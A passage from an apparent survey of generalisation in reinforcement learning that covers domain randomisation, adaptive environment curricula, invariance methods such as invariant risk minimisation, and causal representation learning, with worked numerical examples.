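The team tested the hand on a fixed sequence of 43 steps (26 face rotations and 17 flips of the whole cube), which is as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled cube. Standard software computed the moves, and the policy controlled the fingers. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

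| Policy | H | Average steps completed | Trials reaching half the sequence | Trials completing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks of training | −0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months at larger scale | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |

The last policy had much more training as well as wider ranges, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from the ranges. Akkaya and colleagues made a fairer comparison on an easier task, turning a block to a requested orientation. They trained two policies for the same time with the same settings, one on manual ranges and one on automatic ranges. When tested in simulation on the manual ranges, the manual policy averaged 42.5 successes in a row and the automatic policy 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy averaged 2.7 and the automatic policy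 13.3. The wider, automatic ranges reduced performance only slightly in the conditions the designers had anticipated and improved it a great deal on the real hand, though ten trials per policy leave a wide margin of error.

The same experiments include an accidental test of fixed factors. A policy from the team's earlier work, trained with manually chosen ranges that suited the hardware of the time, had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. When the team reran it, it averaged only 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings.

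The best cube result also depended on sensors inside the cube that reported the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the same policy reached the halfway point in 20% of trials and never finished.

### Generated levels and adaptive selection

In video games, designers can vary whole levels through procedural generation, as Procgen does. A generator varies layout, enemies and obstacles together, without a separate range for each. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) found that agents trained on a single level usually overfit, learning its particulars and failing elsewhere. Training on generated levels helped in some games, but the benefit was reliable only on new levels from the same generator. Success on levels designed by people depended heavily on how the generator worked. For example,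 if a generator never builds dead ends, their absence is a fixed factor.

The number of levels matters too. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the Procgen games, recommended 500 training levels per game because generalisation begins to appear at around that number. Even with 500 levels, agents overfitted heavily in most of the games.

Many generated levels are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so researchers have built programs that select levels during training. In unsupervised environment design, a "teacher" program chooses environments for a "student" agent. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes domain randomisation as the special case in which the teacher assigns all environments the same value and so picks at random. More commonly, the teacher selects environments where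 the agent's regret is high, meaning that its return falls far short of the best possible. Regret is zero on an impossible level, where no agent can earn any return, so the teacher does not select it. *Towards Agent-based Test Support Systems* (2025) explains that some systems use two teachers, one that generates new levels and another that selects difficult ones from those already built.

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return, which is rarely known, so teachers rely on estimates. According to *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), existing estimates miss challenging levels, and the problem gets worse as environments grow. The estimate proposed in the paper outperformed the others in its experiments. Teachers can instead prefer levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always.

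*Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes a teacher algorithm that selects training environments by how unfamiliar their workings are to the agent and how much the agent's reward has recently improved. To estimate unfamiliarity, the method trains several neural networks to predict what will happen and treats disagreement between them as a sign that the agent has more to learn. In one test, the agent had to steer a point through a gate in a wall, and the gate's position and width varied. The agent reached an average return of 6.17, against 5.6 for the next-best method. The designers had specified in advance which gates would count in the final test, so this is evidence of faster learning within a chosen range, not of success beyond it.

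Adaptive selection can also make training less stable. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the mixture of environments changes whenever the teacher changes which environments it favours, so the agent has to estimate the value of its actions while its training data are changing.

### Why breadth can help with factors nobody listed

Supporters of variation in training argue that it prepares agents for more than the factors that designers varied, because a policy that relies on a shortcut loses reward when the shortcut fails in some of the training environments.

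Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, illustrate this with a cross-shaped grid. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour. If the agent trains only on the best route in each context, colour predicts the right move perfectly, and a rule such as "on red, go right" earns full reward. If it also visits the other arms in each context, it encounters every colour with every correct move, so colour no longer predicts the right move. The agent then has to use its position, which it also needs in the test, where the background is white. Their method, which adds a period of exploration at the start of each episode, improved results in new contexts on several benchmarks. But they also found that simply training on extra states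 can make the agent's value estimates less accurate, which offsets part of the benefit.

The robotics experiments contain similar cases. Tobin and colleagues trained detectors that worked on real images with tape and wires on the floor, although the simulator had never put clutter there. They trained another detector to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, and a robot using it picked the can out from among unfamiliar food items in 9 of 10 trials. OpenAI's robot hand could still turn the cube several times when it wore a rubber glove or had some of its fingers tied together, though the team didn't measure how often it succeeded. During training, the team had used neural networks with random weights to disturb the simulation, as a stand-in for physical effects they hadn't modelled.

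Varying one factor can also prepare an agent for changes in another that stayed fixed during training. Suppose the block-pushing robot has no scale and learns to increase its push until the block moves. A 2 kg block on a table with friction 0.8 needs 15.68 N, the same as a 3.2 kg block on the original table. Training with masses up to 4 kg would therefore prepare the robot for the rougher table, because mass and friction affect the required force only through their product. Varying the mass would not help with a tilted table, where the block may slide sideways.

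Pretraining varies the most factors. Developers train a large model on a vast collection of text, images or video before adapting it to a task. Lighting, viewpoint, vocabulary and many other factors vary at once in such data, and nobody has to specify them. The data also include explanations of causes, so a model may learn from text that ice melts in the sun without observing it.

Researchers have also begun to vary the causal structure itself. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) describes training models on questions about randomly generated causal systems, including what would happen after an intervention. Models learned better when training moved gradually from small systems to larger ones, with the total held at 64,800 questions. In a separate experiment, training on more questions led to higher accuracy. But the questions call for written answers,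 and a model that answers them correctly might still fail to act on what it knows.

Tests in games suggest that this gap is real. *PlaySuite* (2026) tested fourteen open pretrained models on a large collection of open-source video games. The models made meaningful progress in only a minority of the games. They misjudged positions, chose the wrong controls or waited. The games paused while the models computed, so slow reactions did not cause the failures. The result covers only open models, and it does not show whether more variety in pretraining would have prevented the failures.

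Success in a game does not prove that an agent understands it. In *CausalGame* (2026), language-model agents survived through trial and error without working out the game's hidden mechanism. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8%, a version with a larger budget scored 67.8%, and the version with the largest budget scored 65.4%.

### What breadth costs

Ten factors with ten values each give ten billion contexts. An agent doesn't have to visit them all, because it can interpolate, but some combinations will be very rare. If the factors are independent, the chance that all ten fall in the top tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion. Automatic widening does little to test such extremes, because it deliberately sets only one factor at a time to its limit.

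Wider ranges also require more training. OpenAI's cube policy used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience. When the team trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the policies with wider ranges took longer to learn. They suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would never learn, because it would succeed too rarely to get useful feedback. Starting with a single environment and gradually widening the ranges avoids some of this.

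An agent that cannot tell which context it is in may also become too cautious. Suppose the robot can push a 2 kg block only once and cannot measure friction. The reward is 1 if the block moves and 0 if it does not. If the push exceeds the required force by more than 3 N, the block flies off the table and the robot receives a penalty instead. A robot trained only at a friction coefficient of 0.5 can push with 9.8 N and succeed every time.

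If friction is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, the force needed to move the block ranges from 5.88 to 15.68 N. The highest average reward then comes from a push of 8.88 N, the strongest that never sends the block off a table. This push moves the block on only 31% of the tables. The original table is not among them, so the wider training has made the robot fail at the task it could do before. If the robot could push several times and remember the results, it would not need to use the same force on every table. OpenAI's hand had this kind of memory, which may be why wider ranges reduced its performance so little in simulation.

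Finally, designers cannot vary a factor they haven't identified, such as joint wear. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) defines environment design as a search over a space of parameters, so a teacher cannot generate environments with worn joints if the space has no parameter for wear. Varying other factors widely may still help, but only if the effects of wear resemble something the agent has experienced.

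### The shorts and ice-cream argument

Another objection applies even when the training data are varied and unlimited. It comes from a forum post about causal confusion, in which a model is mistaken about what causes what, and about whether larger models and more data will cure it. *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a comment on the post, quotes the argument and disputes it. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", or unlike the training data, and "x-risk" for existential risk.)

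Suppose that a model predicts whether people will buy ice cream from whether they are wearing shorts. On sunny days, 90% of people in shorts buy ice cream. On other days, 25% do. The model cannot observe the sun. If s is the share of shorts days that are sunny, the correct prediction for someone in shorts is

0.90 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s).

If 80% of shorts days in the training data are sunny, ordinary training leads the model to predict 77%. In a cloudier town, where only 20% of shorts days are sunny, the true figure is 38%. More data with the same mixture will only make the 77% estimate more precise. Adding data from the cloudier town does not solve the problem if the model cannot tell the towns apart. Trained on equal numbers of shorts days from each, it predicts 57.5%, which is wrong in both.

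The error matters more if the model has to act. A model tasked with selling ice cream might hand out shorts, because people in shorts buy so much of it. But sunny weather causes both, so handing out shorts would not increase sales. The post argues that large models risk making this error when they learn from a fixed dataset and then have to make decisions.

The commenter objects that a deep neural network can discover hidden variables for itself. For example, it might infer a common cause from the way shorts, sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together. In a reply, one of the post's authors accepts that a model could form such hypotheses, but says it could not identify the correct ones without labels for the environments or data from interventions. The strength of the objection depends on what other data the model has. Sunscreen sales could provide a good deal of information about the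 weather, but a model with data only on shorts has nothing from which to infer the sun.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in agents that learn by copying an expert. The agents moved through simulated mazes where hidden disturbances, such as wind or ground tremors, affected their motion. When the distribution of the hidden factors changed after training, the success rate of every agent that used all its observations without a causal analysis fell to near zero. Agents that used a causal analysis to select their observations generally kept much more of their performance, although one of these methods also failed completely in the hardest mazes.

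One reply from supporters of varied training is to give the model a label that identifies its town. The model can then learn 77% for one town and 38% for the other, but a label alone gives it no information about a third town that was not in the training data.

Another option is to let the model see recent history. Suppose it has trained on sequences of days from both towns and now sees ten shorts days, with ice cream sold on four of them. If it considered the towns equally likely beforehand, and the days are independent, this record favours the cloudier town by about 23 to 1. The model should then predict about a 40% chance of ice cream sales on the next shorts day. It still cannot see the sun, but it can estimate how common sunny days are. Agents with memory can estimate friction or mass in the same way.

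Designers can also continue training in the target town. With enough data from that town alone, ordinary training will produce the correct prediction of 38%. This takes time, and the model makes mistakes until then. The prediction will be wrong again if the weather changes, and designers still won't know whether handing out shorts would sell ice cream.

As with blood pressure in the medical example, random assignment would settle that last question, because shorts would then be equally common in sun and cloud. The designers would only need to think of varying the shorts, without knowing that the sun was involved.

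## The case for keeping only relations that hold across environments

Handing out shorts at random would break the link between shorts and sunshine, but designers can rarely randomise every misleading feature. More often they have data from a few environments, and the feature is more reliable in some than in others. Ordinary training pools these data and keeps the feature if it helps on average. Invariance methods instead compare the environments and drop any relation that changes between them.

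The argument is that intervening on one variable doesn't change the mechanisms that determine the others, so the target depends on its direct causes in the same way in every environment, as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. If one factory paints blocks above 2 kg red and another paints blocks above 2.5 kg red, the relation between colour and force differs between the factories, but the relation between friction, mass and force does not. A relation that changes between training environments therefore cannot be the full causal one. But a non-causal relation can also stay the same throughout training if the factor that would disturb it is fixed.

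Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together before training. Shuffling makes the training and test sets alike, but it discards information about which relations changed between sources.

### A thermometer with varying noise

A small example, adapted from one by Arjovsky and colleagues, shows what a comparison can reveal. An agent has to estimate the temperature of a room, Y, from the heater setting, X1, and a thermometer reading, X2. All three are deviations from their averages, on scales where

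Y = X1 + noise with variance 1

X2 = Y + noise with variance t

The heater (X1) affects the temperature, and the temperature affects the thermometer reading (X2). The first noise term stands for sunshine and open windows, and the second for the thermometer's errors. The best linear estimate of the temperature gives X1 the weight t/(t+1) and X2 the weight 1/(t+1), so the reading gets more weight when the thermometer is more accurate.

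Suppose the agent trains in two buildings, one with t = 1 and one with t = 4. The best weights on (X1, X2) change from (0.5, 0.5) in the first to (0.8, 0.2) in the second, which shows that the reading is an unstable predictor. If the agent uses only the heater setting, its best weight is 1 in both buildings. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both gives weights of about (0.71, 0.29). The table gives the average squared error of each rule.

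| Weights on (X1, X2) | t = 1 | t = 4 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), heater only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), best for t = 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 25.25 |
| (0.71, 0.29), ordinary training on both | 0.59 | 0.84 | 8.67 |

Varying t made the rule learned by ordinary training depend less on the thermometer, but that rule still makes large errors when the thermometer is nearly useless. The heater-only rule is unaffected by the thermometer, though its error is larger in both training buildings.

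Now suppose that every training building has the same model of thermometer, with t = 1, so thermometer quality is a fixed factor. The weights (0.5, 0.5) are best in every training building, so they look invariant, and their error is half that of the heater-only rule. A method that selects the most accurate invariant rule will choose them, because comparing environments cannot reveal that a rule depends on a factor that never varied in training. In a building with t = 100, their error will be 25.25, compared with 1 for the heater-only rule.

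### Testing every set of predictors

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction:

1. List every possible set of input variables, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit a regression that predicts the target from those variables, and test whether the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors hold in every environment.
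3. Reject the sets that fail.
4. Report only the variables that belong to all the remaining sets.

The next table applies this to the thermometer example with unlimited data. Where the heater varies, the variance of its setting is 1 in one building and 2 in the other.

| Set of predictors | Only t varies | Only the heater varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | stable | changes | changes |
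| X1 | stable | stable | stable |
| X2 | changes | changes | changes |
| X1 and X2 | changes | stable | changes |
| **Reported causes** | **none** | **X1** | **X1** |

When only t varies, the procedure rules out the thermometer but identifies no cause, because the room temperature has the same distribution in both buildings and the empty set passes. When only the heater varies, the procedure correctly identifies X1 as a cause, but the set of both variables also passes, with the weights (0.5, 0.5) that fail at t = 100. Identifying a cause is therefore easier than finding a rule that holds under every change.

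The procedure's main attraction is that it reports a false cause at most 5% of the time, provided each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time. It reports only variables that appear in every set it has not rejected, so it can report a false cause only if it has rejected the true set of direct causes. The 5% limit holds for any collection of environments, however uninformative. With a single environment the procedure reports nothing, and adding environments can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes.

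Designers need to know which environment each example came from, but not which variables differ between environments, so unknown factors are not a problem as long as they vary. For example, in data from gene-knockout experiments, Peters and colleagues found that one gene's activity varied more in altered cells than in unaltered ones, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. After they accounted for a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant, although the experimenters had not directly altered either gene.

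Identifying all the causes requires environments that vary enough. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, it is enough to intervene on each variable other than the target, alone and in a separate environment, setting it to a value other than its usual average. In some causal graphs, a single intervention on the right variable is enough. The basic method also assumes that nobody intervenes on the target and that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. An extension allows for some hidden variables but is much harder to compute.

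Even the basic method becomes slow with many variables, because the number of sets doubles with each added variable. Twenty variables give about a million sets, and thirty give about a billion. Peters and colleagues suggest screening out irrelevant variables first, but this doesn't help with a camera image, whose individual pixels are not meaningful causes of anything.

### Learning a stable representation

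Invariant risk minimisation, the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, learns its own features. A neural network Φ, the representation, turns the raw input into features, and a simpler function w, the classifier, turns these into a prediction. The representation should be such that one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Writing Rₑ for the average loss, or risk, in environment e, the objective is

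minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e.

This is difficult to solve, because checking the condition means training a new classifier for each environment whenever Φ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. They let Φ make the whole prediction, multiply it by a number w, and measure how steeply the loss changes as w moves away from 1:

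minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

If rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss in some environment, the predictor is not the best one there and the slope is not zero. λ sets the weight of stability relative to accuracy.

In the thermometer example, the weights from ordinary training, (0.71, 0.29), give estimates slightly too small in the building with t = 1 and slightly too large in the one with t = 4. The slope is about −0.24 in the first and +0.24 in the second, so the penalty is about 0.06 × λ for each. The heater-only rule has a slope of zero in both, so it has no penalty. The only other linear rule with no penalty always predicts the average temperature, and its higher error rules it out.

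Two environments suffice here, but the general theorem requires many more. For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are sufficiently diverse and there are more than d − r + d/r of them. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and ten combinations, more than 100 environments are needed. They do not prove this for nonlinear representations. In their experiments, two or three environments were often enough. In a test on coloured digits, for example, accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 17.1% for ordinary training.

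### Equalising the losses

A predictor that relies on an unstable feature usually does better in some environments than in others. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses this as the signal for training. The simpler of its two methods adds a penalty for differences in risk:

minimise: Σₑ Rₑ + β × variance of the risks R₁, …, Rₘ

When t rises from 1 to 4, the error of any linear rule rises by 3b², where b is its weight on the thermometer. The errors in the two training buildings are equal only if b is zero, so a large β pushes training towards the heater-only rule. That rule has a higher error in both buildings, but the paper accepts that good performance elsewhere can require this.

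The second method minimises the highest weighted sum of the training errors. The weights on the errors add up to 1, and none can fall below a chosen limit, which may be negative. If the limit is 0, the method minimises the larger of the two training errors, which gives a rule with weights (0.8, 0.2) and an error of 4.64 at t = 100. If the limit is −1, it minimises twice the error at t = 4 minus the error at t = 1. Because the error grows linearly with t, this equals the error at t = 7, a building that the agent has never seen, and the resulting rule has an error of 2.33 at t = 100. A lower limit extrapolates further. But if t is 1 in every training building, the method cannot extrapolate, and both methods accept a rule with weights (0.5, 0.5). *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) explains that the variance penalty is the practical choice because it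 makes the optimisation smoother.

Equal losses are not always the right goal. If one building is draughtier, so the noise in its temperature has variance 2, the heater-only rule has an error of 2 there and 1 in the other building. The heater has the same effect on the temperature in both, yet risk extrapolation penalises the rule and invariant causal prediction rejects it. But the slope penalty in invariant risk minimisation remains zero.

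Risk extrapolation has an advantage over invariant risk minimisation when environments differ only in how often each input occurs. The relation between the full input and the target is then the same in every environment, so invariant risk minimisation does not favour one accurate predictor over another. Risk extrapolation penalises unequal losses across environments, which can still make a small model fit the rarer inputs better.

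### Stable features for agents

An agent needs more than a good prediction of its next reward, because its actions also affect what happens later. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) adapted invariance to this setting in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*. In a block Markov decision process, the agent cannot see the true state, but each observation can come from only one state. Zhang and colleagues consider families of environments that share the same states, transitions and rewards but differ in how the states appear to the agent. For example, a kitchen robot might have to wash the same dishes in front of different wallpaper.

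Their theory also assumes that the variables at one moment can influence only the reward at that moment and the variables at the next, and that each environment corresponds to an intervention on a single observed variable. Under these assumptions, they prove that an agent can discard every variable except those that affect the reward directly or affect later rewards through other variables. The remaining variables are enough to predict rewards and their own future values in every environment of the family.

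In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward. The agent also needs both velocities, because they influence later rewards indirectly by determining the next position and angle.

When the observation is a list of variables with linear relations, the algorithm works backwards from the reward:

1. Collect transitions from several environments and label each with its environment.
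2. Run invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target.
3. Take each variable found in this way as a new target, and look for the variables at the previous moment that cause it.
4. Stop when no new variables appear, and keep all those found.

If the environments vary enough to identify the causes, the algorithm returns exactly the right variables at a chosen confidence level. To maintain that level over repeated tests, it divides the permitted error rate by the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues tried it on a system with three variables, where the third did not influence the other two. After training in three environments, the algorithm dropped the third variable, and a predictor that used the other two was unaffected when the test environments set the third to new values. A predictor that gave the third variable even a small weight could have an arbitrarily large error.

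For camera images they use neural networks. One network extracts a shared state, from which two others predict the next shared state and the reward. A separate network encodes whatever is specific to the environment. A further network tries to guess from the shared state which environment an image came from, and the first network learns to prevent this. The exact guarantee no longer applies, but Zhang and colleagues do prove a bound for a representation that is valid in both the old and the new environment:

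prediction error in the new environment ≤ δ + 2 × L × W

Here δ is the error in the training environment, L limits how quickly the next state can change as the current one changes, and W is the distance between the distributions of shared states that the agent visits in the two environments. If only the wallpaper changes and the agent visits the same states, W is zero and the error is no larger than in training. If the agent visits unfamiliar states, the bound becomes loose.

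In simulated control tasks with two training environments, the method performed better than training on the pooled data when tested with new camera angles and misleading extra inputs. These changes leave the task itself the same. A table top with different friction changes the transitions, so the theory does not cover it.

Designers can also apply the idea directly to the policy, as Arjovsky and colleagues suggested for reinforcement learning. An invariant policy uses only features for which each action's expected reward is the same in every environment. Suppose the robot earns 1 for a hard push if the block is heavy and 0 if it is light. In one warehouse 90% of red blocks are heavy, and in another 60% are. The expected reward for pushing a red block hard is 0.9 in the first and 0.6 in the second, but for a heavy block it is 1 in both. An invariant policy would therefore use mass and ignore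 colour. In a third warehouse, where only 10% of red blocks are heavy, a policy that pushed every red block hard would earn nothing on 90% of them.

Learning such a policy is harder than this suggests, because an agent's data change as its behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues found invariant risk minimisation very difficult to tune in one of their tasks. The method did better when the agent learned to imitate an expert from a fixed set of recordings, and they suggest this may be because the data did not change.

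### When too few environments hide the problem

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) made the most influential criticism. They analyse a classifier whose inputs mix invariant features with environmental features, and only the environmental features change their relation to the label between environments. They assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective. In the linear case, invariant risk minimisation finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, under mild conditions, the solution with the lowest loss relies on environmental features.

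Unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels, and two scores describe the background of each picture. For cows, the scores average 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these, and the noise is the same throughout. Each score alone is unstable, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments. A predictor that uses this sum as well as the animal's shape satisfies the condition that relations hold across environments, and has a lower loss than one that uses shape alone. A third environment, where both scores average 1 for cows, would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there. If there were three background scores, three environments might not be enough.

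Their result for nonlinear representations is more damaging. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments, and all features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, one version departs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training examples in a million, so its penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, however, it behaves almost exactly like a predictor from ordinary training, and it can be wrong on nearly every example if the correlation between the environmental features and the label has reversed. Similar results hold for risk extrapolation and other alternatives.

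This proves that a bad solution with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that training will find it. A learning algorithm biased towards simple solutions might avoid a predictor that switches rules at the edge of its training data. But avoiding it would then depend partly on that bias, because the objective alone doesn't guarantee it. Designers with a simulator can also create far more environments than researchers who depend on existing datasets. Rosenfeld and colleagues answer that once the training environments cover the possible changes, ordinary training should do just as well.

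Optimisation can also fail to reach an invariant solution. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the loss in a problem with two parameters and finds that it often rises along the path from the ordinary solution to the invariant one, so training that follows the loss downwards may never get there. Training can instead produce a predictor that ignores its inputs, since a constant prediction can be perfectly stable. In one classification test in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), invariant risk minimisation had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing, the same as always answering "50%". A different optimisation method reduced the test loss to 0.51, and the paper's own variant reached 0.46 to 0.47, about the same as a predictor that was not given the misleading feature.

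Other variants address different weaknesses:

- Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, slightly change the variance penalty to give it a firmer theoretical basis and a method for choosing its strength.
- Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, recast the problem as a game. Its equilibria, in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, are exactly the invariant predictors, even for nonlinear models.
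- *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a second criterion to filter out features that only appear invariant, such as the sum of the background scores.
- Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, show that the original penalty measures how much the loss varies as the classifier changes. They replace its squared form with an absolute one, which allows a wider range of losses and representations.

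The game is a better way to find predictors that are invariant across the training environments, but those predictors may not be invariant elsewhere. A predictor can satisfy any of these criteria while depending on a factor that never varied in training.

All these methods also need to know which environment each example came from. A simulator can record this, but many datasets do not contain it. Splitting the data at random does not help, because the parts will have the same distribution. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training with either of two hand-made splits of a set of coloured digits. Peters and colleagues show that a split can safely use any variable that the target does not influence, such as one determined before the target. A poor choice of such a variable makes their method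 less informative but does not make it report false causes more often.

### The price of ignoring a useful feature

A stable predictor can also be a poor one. Suppose sunshine and draughts affect the room much more than before, so that the noise in its temperature has variance 9. The heater-only rule then has an error of 9 in every building. Ordinary training with t = 1 and t = 4 produces a rule that relies mostly on the thermometer and has an average error of about 2. This rule is better until t exceeds 14, more than three times the highest value in training, so designers who expect ordinary thermometers have good reason to keep it.

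The problem is worse when the model can represent only a limited range of functions. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the target equals X², X is distributed symmetrically around zero, and the model can only multiply X by a constant. The only invariant rule is then to predict zero every time, even though X completely determines the target.

Supporters can reply that designers choose the strength of the penalty, and can accept some dependence on an unstable feature when they expect only small changes. Designers may also be able to avoid the choice. In the original example, an agent that knew t could use the weights t/(t+1) and 1/(t+1) in every building. This rule is invariant, and its error is 0.5 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 100, so it is never worse than using the heater alone. To learn it, the agent would have to train with several values of t and be able to measure or estimate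 the noise in a new building.

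## The case for learning the factors separately

An agent can adjust its rule to a thermometer's noise only if it has a value for that noise, separate from everything else it has learned about the building. An agent that works from camera images rarely has such values. Its neural network turns the pixels into numbers called features, which need not correspond to position, lighting or any other factor. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover the factors, and the causal links among them, from raw observations.

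Supporters argue that learning the factors separately limits the damage when something changes. New wallpaper alters most of the pixels in an image, so it can alter every feature the policy uses. If one feature represents the wallpaper and the others don't depend on it, only that feature becomes unfamiliar, and the policy can still rely on the rest. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. Unlike an invariance method, it doesn't have to discard anything, so a robot that keeps colour in its own feature can ignore it when pushing blocks and use it when sorting them. *DSReg* (2026) describes the benefit more concretely, pointing out that many components built on a learned model, such as a controller for one object or a monitor for one factor, use only a few variables at a time.

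### Why independent features are not enough

If the factors are statistically independent, an obvious approach is to look for independent features. The β-VAE, an early method, compresses each image into a few features that it can use to reconstruct the image, and adds a penalty when the features depend on each other.

But many sets of independent features fit the same images. Suppose a set of images differs only in the position of a block, u, and the brightness of a lamp, v. Both are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

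a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2.

These are also independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. One can calculate either pair from the other, so both allow perfect reconstruction, and no number of images can show that u and v are the right pair. Factors with other continuous distributions have the same problem, because one can transform each into a normally distributed variable before mixing them.

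If the lamp becomes 4 units brighter, a rises by 2.8 and b falls by 2.8. The two changes cancel in the block's position, which is still (a + b)/√2, but a neural network that has only encountered values between −2 and 2 might not cancel them correctly at 2.8. In the encoding (u, v), the value for position would not change.

*Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by researchers who developed two methods of this kind, cites a general proof by Locatello and colleagues (2019) that independent samples alone cannot reveal the true factors.

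### What makes the factors identifiable

An intervention on the lamp would distinguish the two encodings, because it changes one feature in (u, v) and two in (a, b). The learner doesn't need to know which factor the intervention changed. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) studies data from several environments, each with an unidentified intervention. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. With two causal variables, ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough for identifiability, apart from some exceptional coincidences that the proof excludes. With more variables, two different perfect interventions on each guarantee identifiability.

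Designers can also record the lamp's brightness for some of the images and train one feature to match these labels. But an exploring agent produces its images as it goes, so nobody can label them in advance.

Changes over time can also help a learner reject the mixture. If the block moves slowly, its position might have a correlation of 0.9 with its position one step earlier, while a flickering lamp might have a correlation of only 0.1. The present value of a then has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the next value of b, whereas neither u nor v predicts the other's future values. If the block and lamp changed at the same rate, the correlation between a and the next value of b would be zero, and the learner could not use it to reject the mixture.

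Temporal Disentanglement (TED), one of the methods in the blog post, uses such patterns. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs of consecutive observations from mismatched pairs while processing each feature separately. In the tests, agents trained with TED adapted faster to new colours than agents trained with the same learning algorithm without it.

### A theorem for agents that act

An agent's own actions can play the part of interventions. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove this for a world with d hidden factors, s₁ to s_d. Each factor's next value depends on some of the present factors, the agent's action a, and noise. The image x is a function g of the factors:

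sᵢ at time t = fᵢ(some factors at t − 1, action at t − 1, noiseᵢ)

x at time t = g(all factors at t)

An encoder turns each image into d features z₁ to z_d, each between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the encoder, together with a model p that predicts the next features, to minimise

−E[log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)] − λ × H(zₜ), with λ > 1.

The first term favours features that are easy to predict. By itself it would allow the encoder to discard information, so the second term rewards entropy H, a measure of how widely the features vary.

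The theorem assumes that

- the noise terms are independent of each other and of the previous state and action;
- g is smooth and invertible, so each image corresponds to exactly one state;
- for every state there are 2d + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects.

Under these assumptions, any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies

zᵢ = rᵢ(s_π(i)) for every i,

where π is a reordering of the factors and each rᵢ is an invertible function of one variable. Every feature therefore depends on exactly one factor. The order and the scale remain ambiguous. Feature 3 might be the block's position measured from right to left on a stretched scale, and someone would have to find that out afterwards.

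The third assumption requires the actions to affect both where a factor is likely to go and how predictable it is. For each factor, the log probability of its next value, s, has a slope and a curvature, which gives 2d numbers per action. Subtracting the numbers for one reference action from those for each of the others gives a square matrix, which must be invertible. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the factor's expected value is f, the slope is −(s − f)/σ² and the curvature is −1/σ². If the actions change only f, every curvature stays the same, so half the matrix is zeros and it is not invertible. If they change only σ, the slope and curvature change in a fixed proportion, and the matrix is again not invertible.

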